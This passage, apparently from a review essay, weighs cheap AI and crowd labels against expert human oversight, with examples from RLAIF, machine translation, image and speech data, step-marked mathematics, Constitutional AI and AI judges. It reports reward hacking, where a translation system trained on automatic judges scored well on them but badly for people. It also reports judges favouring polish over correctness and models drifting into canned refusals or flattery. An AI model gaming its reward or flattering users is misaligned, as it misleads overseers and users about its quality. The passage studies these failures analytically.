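The price gap is much wider for preference labels. In *HRLAIF*, a study from the Chinese company Tencent, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 compare nine answers to each prompt, for ¥0.32 per prompt. They put the cost of human labels at about ¥150 per prompt, with three people judging each pair, though their price of ¥6.3 per pair would come to ¥227 for the 36 pairs. They also tried a more careful method for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, in which GPT-3.5 checked each answer against a standard one and ranked correct answers above wrong ones. That raised the cost to ¥0.35. The table gives the share of GPT-3.5's choices that human checkers judged right.

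| Type of prompt | Basic AI labels | AI labels with answer checking |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | 78% |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Other | 57% | 57% |
| All | 59% | 68% |

By the value formula, a label that is 59% accurate is worth about 0.03 of a perfect one. At these prices, it would still give about 14 times as much value per yuan as a human label that was always right. However, when a model was trained on the basic labels, human reviewers preferred its answers to the old model's 58% of the time, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. GPT-3.5 had favoured detailed, well-presented answers over correct ones. Because this error was systematic, the formula's factor of 14 means little.

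With answer checking, the satisfactory share rose to 65%, although that training run also included about 1,000 extra prompts on safety. The ¥0.35 doesn't include the cost of the standard answers. Public datasets usually come with them, but people would have to write them for private datasets. Each standard answer improves the labels on all 36 pairs for its prompt, so a developer may get more from an expert's answer by giving it to the AI judge than by training on it directly.

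These results are rough. The test had only 240 prompts, so the fall in satisfactory answers is a difference of 11 answers, and the rise is a difference of five. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than the judges available in 2026. Unlike Lee and colleagues, who compared RLAIF with RLHF, Li and colleagues did not train a model on human labels, so their figures show how much money AI labels save but not how much quality is lost.

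### Getting more from unreliable labels

How useful weak labels are also depends on how a developer uses them. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied training in which both demonstrations and comparisons are unreliable. Small models supplied both for larger ones, on school mathematics, database queries and instructions that included some unsafe requests. The larger models trained on the demonstrations did better than the small models that wrote them, as Burns and colleagues would have expected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, then added little or nothing and sometimes made the model worse.

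DPO did help when the comparisons were perfect, so the problem came largely from errors in the comparisons. Like RLHF, DPO penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. With a weak penalty, the policy learned the errors in the comparisons. A strong penalty prevented that but also stopped the policy from changing enough to correct the mistakes it had learned from the demonstrations.

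Ye and colleagues got more from the same kind of comparison by using it to repair the demonstrations. They split the demonstrations in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model answer the prompts from the half it hadn't seen. The unreliable judge then chose between the old answer and the new one. In each round, they replaced up to 15% of the demonstrations with new answers and trained a fresh model on the result. This beat DPO in all four pairings of model and task that they tested. Although many of the judge's choices were wrong, replacing demonstrations without them made the models worse.

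The method also beat DPO when the human labels were produced in a hurry. Workers had one or two minutes to write a demonstration and up to a minute to make a comparison. One worker, asked to explain "random forest", a machine-learning method, described an unmapped forest. In the comparison stage, a worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Time pressure may not produce the same mistakes as a task that is beyond the rater's ability, and Ye and colleagues didn't test RLHF with a separate reward model. Their results still suggest that a curve of quality against cost depends on the training method as much as on the labels.

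### Do millions of cheap preference pairs help?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested quantity on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, many of them labelled by AI, and trained reward models on them. In an early version of the experiment, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over their initial reward model. Adding more checked pairs kept improving the results. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 checked pairs, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

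Having people filter the added pairs raised the average score across several benchmarks by 2.3 points, while having language models do it raised the score by only 0.1, which could be chance. Filtering by language models raised the score by 0.9 points more when the models could see similar examples that people had already labelled.

Human labels varied just as much. In a separate comparison, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Labels from people who also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain raised it by 1.1. The gain was 3.2 under the full procedure, which let people use search engines and AI assistants. A hurried human label may therefore be little more useful than an AI one, and a developer who compares AI labels only with hurried human ones will underestimate what strong labels could do.

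This is the best evidence here against the premise that cheap labels are good enough on what developers measure, but it isn't evidence against using them. People labelled only a small part of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset, and language models and reward models extended their judgements to the rest. Liu and colleagues say they couldn't afford to try the strongest reasoning models of the time as labellers, so fully automatic checking may work better now. They don't report what the human work cost, so we can't calculate a cost per point from their results.

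A reward model's benchmark score may not predict how well a policy trained with it will perform. On RewardBench, then the standard test of reward models, Liu and colleagues found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 often came with no improvement on other benchmarks. A developer who chose labels by their RewardBench results could pay for gains that appear only on that test.

### What average accuracy leaves out

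Most of these experiments measure how often a model is right on average, which is a poor guide to rare, serious failures. If one output in a thousand contains such a failure, a classifier that misses them all loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. The accuracies in the first table have standard deviations of one to seven points across repeated runs, so a loss that small would be undetectable. At that rate, a test of 240 prompts, like the one in *HRLAIF*, would have a 79% chance of containing no such failure.

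Mallen and Belrose tested their models on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, which hides how poorly a classifier can do when the cases it must find are rare. If a classifier that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case had to find the one dangerous output in a thousand, it would raise about 100 false alarms and still have a one-in-ten chance of missing the dangerous output.

Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that their benchmarks aren't reliable enough to study accuracy above 99%. They suggest that strong labels might matter more at that level, because they settle the difficult cases, or less, because a model that accurate has probably already learned the task well. Without data, neither seems clearly more likely. But the difficult cases are often the ones that matter for safety, and they are also where a weak judge is most likely to be wrong in the same way every time.

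Measuring this would take many strong labels. To be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than one output in a thousand, a developer has to check about 3,000 outputs and find no serious failures. Experts spent roughly an hour on each comparison in *GDPval*. At that rate, the checking would take about a year and a half of full-time work. The budgets in these experiments cover labels for training, not this checking.

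## What happened in earlier cases in machine learning?

Most of the experiments above used a single generation of models. Other parts of machine learning adopted cheap oversight ten or twenty years ago, long enough ago to see what it missed and whether developers went back to expensive oversight.

### Machine translation

Around 2000, developers of translation systems relied on people to read the output and judge whether a system had improved. That could take weeks or months, while developers changed their systems every day. *BLEU* (Papineni et al., 2002) proposed paying people to translate a test set once, then using a program to score any system by how closely its output matched those translations.

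The program counts how many of the output's words, and its sequences of two, three and four words, also appear in a reference. A word counts only as often as it occurs there. Without that cap, an output consisting of "the" seven times would match "The cat is on the mat" perfectly, but with it only two of the seven words count. Because very short outputs could still do well, the score includes a length penalty *L*:

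BLEU = *L* × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^(1/4),

where *p*ₙ is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that match. *L* is 1 if the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), for an output of *c* words and a reference of *r*, so an output half the length of the reference keeps only 37% of its score.

To test BLEU, Papineni and colleagues collected translations of 50 Chinese sentences by three commercial systems and two people. Twenty raters, none of them professional translators, scored the results. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for native English speakers, who judged only how well the translations read, and 0.96 for native Chinese speakers. But high correlations are easy to get with five translators when three are clearly worse than the other two. The Chinese speakers rated the two human translators about the same, while BLEU scored them at 0.19 and 0.26.

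BLEU could be badly wrong about a single sentence. A system that wrote "East Asian economy" lost points if every reference had "economy of East Asia". Papineni and colleagues expected such errors to cancel out over a whole test set, as random errors do, and wrote that "quantity leads to quality". They called BLEU an "understudy" to human judges, for use when developers needed quick or frequent evaluations. In a conference abstract, Papineni (2002) described it as "cheap, fast, and good". Developers soon used BLEU in training too, after *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) showed how to tune a system's parameters directly for the score.

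WMT, the annual machine translation competition, continued to use human judges, but to save money the organisers used researchers and crowd workers. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators rejudge part of the 2020 competition. The professionals marked every error they found in a passage, usually scoring five points for a serious error and one for a minor one. For Chinese to English, WMT's raters had ranked a human translation last of nine. The professionals ranked both of the human translations they judged above all the machine translations, with about 3.5 error points per passage compared with 5.0 for the best machine.

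Nearly all the automatic scores that Freitag and colleagues tested agreed with the professionals better than WMT's own crowdsourced ratings did, but only for ranking machines against one another. The automatic scores were least reliable on the best translations, which were the human ones. When these were included, the average rank correlation between the automatic scores and the professionals' ratings fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for English to German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese to English.

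Crowd workers' ratings of machine translations may have become less reliable as the translations improved. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd ratings had used older, weaker systems. A developer therefore can't validate a cheap judge once and rely on the result for years.

BLEU eventually lost its place, mostly to other automatic scores. In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) compared professional ratings with 13 scores that use reference translations, and BLEU came last. The best scores came from neural networks fine-tuned for the task, and the organisers had encouraged entrants to train on the professionals' error marks. Expert judgements had become training data for a cheap automatic score, much as human preferences do in RLHF. Language models have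 since been used to score translations too. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie et al. (2025) reported that they were strong at ranking whole systems, but that older scores based on reference translations did better on individual passages.

These better scores may favour systems that use them to choose between candidate translations, a problem that BLEU's inventors didn't discuss. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gave this warning about its automatic ranking of that year's entries, published in August 2025. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that ranking in every language pair but one. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the human judging that followed. The table shows five of the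 pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT had ranked first automatically. Scores are out of 100, and a range of places means that the differences were too small to separate the systems.

| From English to | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Best machine, human score | Shy-hunyuan-MT's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
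| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

According to Kocmi and colleagues, this probably happened because the system's developers had trained it with two automatic judges as the reward, one of them a language model. A reference judge is meant to guard against this risk. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still good in several languages, and in ten language pairs it won the category for systems built under the competition's restrictions, so the result isn't evidence that the training was useless. But the automatic ranking didn't reveal the difference in the system's quality between Czech and Egyptian Arabic.

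Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them. That undermines the central idea of BLEU, that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional's. *REBEAL* (2026) argues that human references are no longer the best translations and that automatic scores don't reflect this.

Machine translation evaluation has since moved back toward human judging. WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every entry in that year's competition except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. Human judging can be useful even on a smaller scale. Freitag and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 950 ratings per system would nearly reproduce their full ranking for English to German, and about 3,700 for Chinese to English. Collecting that many ratings is affordable once a year, but not for every change a developer makes or every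 step of a training run.

### Images and speech

BLEU replaced people with a program, whereas in image and speech recognition, non-experts first replaced experts. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested the same kind of replacement on language tasks in *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?*. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to do five tasks that experts had already done, such as rating the emotion in a headline or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They collected more than 21,000 labels for about $26. On the emotion task, the mean rating from four workers was enough, on average, to match one expert.

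Most fluent readers can do the tasks that Snow and colleagues gave to crowd workers, so the workers' mistakes were largely careless and averaging helped. Judging a good translation is different, because raters who can't read the original will miss the same errors. This probably explains why crowd labels worked for Snow and colleagues but failed at WMT, where the crowd's errors were systematic.

Crowd labour also made much larger datasets possible. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, collected images from search engines and had workers check whether each one showed a given object, asking for more votes on harder categories. ImageNet grew to about 14 million images, and a subset of 1.2 million became the standard training set for image recognition. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's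 validation set, which researchers use for testing, were wrong.

That mattered more as models improved. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected new labels for the same test images and found that recent models had improved much less on the new labels than on the old ones. Some models predicted the new labels better than the original labels did. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of experts reviewed the remaining mistakes of leading models and found that nearly half were not mistakes. As in translation, experts returned to check the test after models had become about as accurate as its labels.

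By then, developers had found a cheaper source of training labels than crowd workers. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues at Facebook trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion Instagram images. Hashtags are poor labels because people tag what they want to say about a photograph and leave out most of what is in it. Even so, after further training on ImageNet's crowd labels, the best network reached 85.4% accuracy, a record at the time. The hashtags supplemented the crowd labels rather than replacing them, teaching general visual features while the crowd labels taught the task itself.

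OpenAI's CLIP skipped the second stage. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it to match 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short description of each category and picks the closest. It did as well on ImageNet as ResNet-50, a well-known earlier network, without using any of the 1.2 million labels ResNet-50 was trained on. But it correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, which even simple methods can classify almost perfectly, and it was weak at counting objects and finding tumours in tissue samples. A model trained on web captions learns about the things people caption, and few people caption pictures of single digits or slides of lymph nodes.

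The same thing happened in speech recognition. The usual training set, LibriSpeech, had about 1,000 hours of audiobooks with carefully matched text. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio with whatever transcripts came with it, after filtering out those that looked machine-made. Whisper did about as well on the LibriSpeech test as a good model trained on LibriSpeech, and made 55% fewer errors on average on other recordings. The small, careful dataset was less useful for training for most purposes because its recordings were all alike, even though its labels were accurate. Cheap labels can cover kinds of examples that nobody would have paid to label, a benefit that the formulas for label accuracy leave out.

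Whisper also sometimes invents text. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of the transcripts they examined contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. This barely affects the average error rate, but it could be serious in a medical record. The organisers of the 2025 translation competition had the same problem when they used Whisper to transcribe videos. They switched to an older version when the newer one made things up, and for Czech they had people correct the transcripts before translating them.

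Some developers have also gone back to paying for descriptions of images. For *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), Deitke, Clark and colleagues had people describe pictures aloud for 60 to 90 seconds each, which produced far more detail than a web caption. They collected these descriptions because they wanted to build an open model without copying the outputs of a commercial one. Because the descriptions were used to train the model rather than test it, this is a more complete return to the expensive method than any in translation. The dataset is still small compared with the hundreds of millions of captions that CLIP was trained on.

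### Rules in place of hand labels at Google

Google has hundreds of classifiers that sort content by topic or type, and people had traditionally labelled the training examples for each. Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Snorkel DryBell*, replaced most of that labelling with short programs called labelling functions. Each function votes yes or no on an item, or abstains. For example, a function for finding content about celebrities might vote no if an existing name-recognition model finds no people in the text.

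The functions often disagree, and nobody knows the right answers. DryBell estimates each function's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, assuming that their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. It then combines the votes into a probability for each item and trains an ordinary classifier on those probabilities. The classifier can learn from clues that none of the functions use. It can also run in real time, while many of the functions are too slow or expensive for that.

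Bach and colleagues compared this with hand labelling on two tasks. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of relevant items that are found.

| | Topic task | Product task |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling functions | 10 | 8 |
| Unlabelled examples | 684,000 | 6.5 million |
| Hand labels needed to match the result | about 80,000 | about 12,000 |
| Larger hand-labelled set | 175,000 | 50,000 |
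| Shortfall against the larger set | 4.6 F1 points | 5.1 F1 points |

In both tasks, hand labels gave better results once there were enough of them. Mallen and Belrose found the same shift towards quality at larger budgets. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because the topic task's comparison depends on about 95 relevant items, fewer than 1% of its 11,000 test items.

DryBell still required hand labels. The developers used 11,000 on the topic task and 14,000 on the product task while writing the functions and tuning the classifier. On the product task, the functions only matched the performance of 12,000 hand labels, so it would be misleading to say that DryBell saved 12,000 labels there. A fairer comparison is with training directly on the development labels. DryBell improved on that F1 by a relative 5.2% on the product task and 17.5% on the topic task.

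When Bach and colleagues removed the functions that used Google's internal models, its database of facts and other resources too slow or expensive for live use, only simple pattern-matching rules remained. Classifiers trained on labels from those rules did worse than ones trained on the development labels alone, by 14% on the topic task and 37% on the product task. The cheap labels had been good because Google had already paid for years of work on other systems. A company without such resources would probably have got much less from eight or ten rules.

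Speed was the other attraction. The product task arose because Google had widened a category to include accessories and parts, which made all the existing "no" labels unreliable. Reusing even the old "yes" labels slightly lowered accuracy. An engineer can rewrite a function in an afternoon, while a new set of hand labels can take months. So a cheap method can be the better choice even when an expensive one is more accurate, if the task changes before the expensive labels arrive.

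### Marking every step or only the answer

Marking a mathematics solution line by line takes someone who can follow the argument, while checking the final answer takes only an answer key. For language models, checking the final answer was the cheap option from the beginning, but it was not obviously good enough, because a model can get the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, compared the two kinds of feedback on school math problems. One model learned to imitate human solutions, including the steps, and another learned by reinforcement from final answers alone. They gave wrong answers about equally often, 22.3% of the time for the first model and 23.5% for the second. But when the answer was right, the first model's reasoning contained a mistake in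 11.4% of cases and the second's in 19.8%. A developer who measured only final answers would have missed most of the difference. This is unusually direct evidence for the fourth premise, that training on cheap labels can sacrifice qualities the labels don't measure.

The same experiments also contain evidence against it. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores for individual steps agreed fairly well with human marks. Recognising sound steps is apparently easier for a network than learning every way of reaching a right answer by luck. In the best case, adding reward models reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%. Training partly preserved sound reasoning because it correlated with right answers, which were what was measured.

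OpenAI then paid for step marking on a large scale. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human marks on the steps of about 75,000 solutions to competition problems. They had a model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used a reward model to choose one. The chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time with a reward model trained on step marks and 72.4% with one trained on final answers. Taking the most common answer gave 69.6%. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, and training on step marks again gave better results. To keep this comparison affordable, they used the large step-trained model instead of people to mark the solutions.

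Others soon automated the marking altogether. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues had a model continue a partial solution several times from each step, and counted the step as good if any continuation reached the known answer. This took more computing, but it improved models' accuracy without any human marks. The automatic labels can be wrong, however, because a model can recover from a bad step or go wrong after a good one. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), working on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared such labels with human marks in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The reward model trained on human marks was the best at finding mistakes in reasoning, even though there were fewer human marks to train on.

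By then the field was already moving away from marking steps. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded for correct final answers and for following a required format. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to above 70%. DeepSeek had tried marking steps and gave three reasons for dropping it. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic marks were unreliable and people couldn't mark enough steps. Third, the model being trained would learn to exploit a reward model that marked steps, and the reward model would then need retraining.

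These reasons have more to do with scale than accuracy, as we would expect if the argument for displacement is right. Two of them are also objections to using a weak judge of steps, rather than to human marking in general. And an answer check is both cheap and nearly always right about whether the final answer is correct, so this case doesn't show that many inaccurate labels are better than a few accurate ones.

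The most visible loss was readability. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and mixed languages, because the reward did not depend on whether a person could read it. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on several thousand readable examples, some of which people had edited, and added a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek kept that reward even though it slightly reduced accuracy. If developers chose by measured results, as the third premise of the argument states, DeepSeek would have dropped it. But DeepSeek had a commercial reason to fix messy reasoning, because it is obvious to any user who looks at it, while a wrong step in a tidy solution is much easier to overlook.

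Expert grading came back for mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a known one. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues had mathematicians grade an initial set of proofs, then trained a model to grade others in the same way. In the last rounds of training, automatic grading replaced the mathematicians entirely.

### The Bitter Lesson

People who expect cheap methods to win often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers did well for a while with methods that built in their own understanding of the problem, but simpler methods that used more computing eventually overtook theirs. He concludes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation".

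Sutton's claim is about how to build learning systems, and it applies only loosely to oversight. Chess and Go are not cases of weak labels replacing strong ones, because the rules determine who won and so give a program a perfect label after every game at almost no cost. The turn to answer checking in mathematics fits Sutton's pattern best, because a simple reward and a great deal of computing replaced human ideas about good reasoning. Snorkel DryBell fits it oddly, because the cheap method was the one that relied on engineers' knowledge, and it did worse than hand-labeled examples once there were enough of them.

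Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, doubts that language models support the lesson. Sutton's essay covers the knowledge that researchers build into a system, but not the knowledge in the training data. A Go program can generate unlimited games to learn from, but people had to write the text that a language model learns from. In Rogers's view, synthetic text doesn't remove this dependence, because the model that generates it also learned from human writing. Rogers therefore thinks that scaling has increased the reliance on human knowledge while reducing researchers' control over it. Sutton has also called it an open question whether language models are an instance of the lesson, since they use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

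Rogers is right about where an AI judge's abilities come from, and DryBell's dependence on Google's earlier work is a good small example. But it doesn't follow that developers must keep paying people to judge outputs. An AI judge is cheap because developers can repeatedly use knowledge that people have already written down. The objection is stronger where that knowledge is lacking. Rogers notes that the world keeps changing and that language has a long tail of rare cases, and nobody knows which of them a model has missed. Mathematics is the clearest exception, because checking an answer gives a model information about its particular attempt that no person had to write.

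Some safety researchers accept the lesson and conclude that methods for making AI safe should also improve with more computing power, or they will fall behind the systems they are meant to control. One candidate is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, and the hope is that longer and deeper debates lead to more trustworthy verdicts.

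If this worked, replacing expensive oversight with cheap oversight would be much less worrying, because the cheap method would also be the one that improved. But more computing helps only if it brings the method closer to the right result. A judge that scores confident answers above correct ones may only do so more consistently when given more computing. Supporters of the proposal recognise this, and they want theorists to work out what result each method would reach with unlimited computing, and experimenters to check whether real systems meet the theory's conditions.

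### Replacements that failed

BLEU, ImageNet, CLIP and *DeepSeek-R1* are famous because they worked, so they don't show that cheap methods usually succeed. Sutton's examples have the same weakness. A team that tries cheap labels, gets a poor model and goes back to paying experts has little reason to publish, and others have little reason to remember the attempt. Estimating the success rate would require a list of attempts drawn up before anyone knew the results, and no such list seems to exist.

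Failures do appear in papers about something else, such as the 12 million unchecked preference pairs that did not improve Liu and colleagues' reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* is unusual in having a section on unsuccessful attempts, but the two it describes are step marking, which is the more expensive method, and a search technique borrowed from game-playing programs.

Medical imaging has a better-documented case. In 2017, Wang, Peng and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health released a set of chest X-rays, later expanded to about 112,000 images and known as ChestX-ray14. They used a program to extract the labels from radiologists' written reports instead of having radiologists label the images, and they checked the program against the text of a sample of reports. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, checked the labels against the images. *Exploring large-scale public medical image datasets*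 (2019) reports that labels marking a condition as present were correct less often than the documentation claimed, mostly by 10 to 30 percentage points. By then, researchers had been training and testing models on those labels for about two years.

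## How well do AI judges do in place of human raters?

An AI judge can replace the people who supply preference labels in RLHF because, unlike the program that labelled the chest X-rays, it at least looks at what it is labelling.

### How an AI judge produces a label

One of Lee and colleagues' tests used summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, somebody wanted a refund of the adoption fee for kittens that turned out to have a parasite. One summary mentioned the diagnosis and the adoption agency's disclaimer about vet bills, and the other was two short sentences. The judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, labelled pairs like this in four steps.

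1. The prompt contains instructions, the post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2. A detailed version of the instructions defines coherence, accuracy and coverage, as a guide for human raters would.
2. The judge writes an explanation of which summary is better. The researchers add it to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=".
3. They read off the probabilities that the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescale them to add up to 1.
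4. They repeat the process with the summaries in the opposite order and average the results.

If the judge gives the longer summary a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the label is 0.7. Researchers call this a soft label, while a hard label records only the winner. The reward model then learns scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ that minimise

−0.7 ln *P* − 0.3 ln(1 − *P*),

where *P* is the chance, by the same formula as in RLHF, that the summary scoring *r*₁ is preferred.

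For this pair alone, the minimum is at *P* = 0.7, which puts the scores about 0.85 points apart. With a hard label, a wider gap always fits better, so no minimum exists. Soft labels therefore keep the reward model from exaggerating small differences.

Averaging a judge's labels over both orders of the summaries matters most for weak judges. When the order was swapped, the largest PaLM 2 chose the same position again for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. If a judge favours whichever summary comes first, the two results cancel and the averaged label is near 0.5. The reward model then learns almost nothing from that pair, but it doesn't learn to favour a position. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on training AI agents to handle personal information, still averages over both orders.

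Asking the judge for more explanations made it agree with people less often. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations for each pair and averaged the results, agreement fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. In one of the explanations sampled for the kitten example, the judge wrote that the shorter summary named the parasite, though only the longer one did.

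Besides labelling pairs once for a reward model, the judge can score every output directly during training. For this, Lee and colleagues took the probability *P*(*i*) of each score from 1 to 10 and used the average,

score = 1 × *P*(1) + 2 × *P*(2) + … + 10 × *P*(10),

rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A judge that puts 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on 8 gives 7.4. Labelling once makes a very large judge affordable. For direct scoring, they used the smallest PaLM 2 to save computing, and people still preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small judge.

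### Constitutional AI

The first large test of AI labels replaced only some of the human ones. To train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness from crowd workers and 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness from a language model. The model made each comparison using one of 16 written principles, picked at random, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". They trained a single reward model on both sets.

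Before this, the assistant had learned from its own corrections. A model had criticised its answers in light of a principle and then rewritten them. For example, it replaced an answer that recommended an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi with one that advised against breaking in.

Crowd workers then talked to pairs of models and picked the better reply. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the model trained with AI harmlessness labels less harmful than one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the two kinds of label had different aims. The workers who produced the human labels chose the more harmless answer, which probably favoured canned refusals such as "I can't answer that". For the new test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection if both were equally harmless. The result therefore shows an advantage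 of written principles, which a developer can change as easily as Google's labelling functions, but not that the AI judge was better than people given the same instructions would have been.

Training on AI labels also caused problems. With too much training, the model became harsh, or told most people who sent it hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". When the judge reasoned before choosing, it gave its choice a probability close to 100%, and the policy's answers became more extreme. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which by the formula above keeps the ideal gap for any one pair to about 0.4 points.

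### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI labels, so its results couldn't show how AI feedback alone compares with human feedback. Lee and colleagues trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels for the same pairs of answers. Human raters compared each policy's answers with those of a baseline trained without reinforcement learning. For harmlessness, they instead judged each answer separately.

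| Measure | AI labels | Human labels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to baseline | 71% | 73% | – |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% | – |
| Helpful answers preferred to baseline | 63% | 64% | – |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% | – |
| Answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% | 64% |

When people directly compared the policy trained on AI labels with the one trained on human labels, they chose the AI-labelled one 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness. An AI label cost about 6 cents and a human one about 67 cents. Both figures are estimates from 2023 price lists, and the AI figure uses GPT-4's prices although PaLM 2 did the labelling. For summaries, combining both kinds of label gave no improvement over human labels alone.

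The two policies were trained with equal numbers of labels, so the AI labels did as well as the human ones without outnumbering them. That is surprising given how often the two kinds of label differed. With the best prompts, the AI judge agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, 72% of harmlessness pairs and 69% of helpfulness pairs. If the human choices were always right, a helpfulness label from the judge would be worth only about 0.15 of a human one under the value formula. The reward model trained on AI labels also matched human choices less often on new helpfulness pairs, 67.8% of the time compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. But the policies trained with these reward models were about equally good.

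Agreement with people seems to be a poor guide to how useful a judge's labels are, and which pairs the judge gets wrong may matter more than how many. In one experiment, a judge agreed with people 76.1% of the time with one prompt and 78.0% with another. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on the second prompt's labels 59% of the time (55% after adjusting for length), even though the reward model trained on those labels matched human choices less often than the other one (74.2% compared with 77.9%). In another experiment, the smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, but the policy trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time.

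### How far the result extends

In the main experiment, the largest PaLM 2 judged the work of the smallest, but a company training its most capable model has no larger model to use as a judge. Lee and colleagues partly answered this objection with the 68% result, where judge and policy were the same size. They also had a model score its own helpfulness answers during training, and people preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66% of the time.

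These tasks were easy to judge, though. The summaries averaged about 160 characters, and anyone could check one by reading the post. A judge no more capable than the policy may do well on such summaries but badly on a long proof or a legal contract, where finding a mistake takes as much skill as avoiding it. The paper recommends trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

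The human labels came mostly from crowd workers, whose ratings are also flawed. Lee and colleagues note that the judge's 78% agreement with human raters compares well with the 73–77% agreement between people on the summary dataset. But the 73–77% is an estimate for the whole dataset, and they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had been very confident. Those pairs were probably easier.

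The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the methods are equal. The human evaluation spread about 2,000 prompts over all the comparisons, so a difference of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. The harmlessness test counts a useless refusal as harmless, so the 88% doesn't measure how much helpfulness the policy lost, if any.

### How much does the feedback add?

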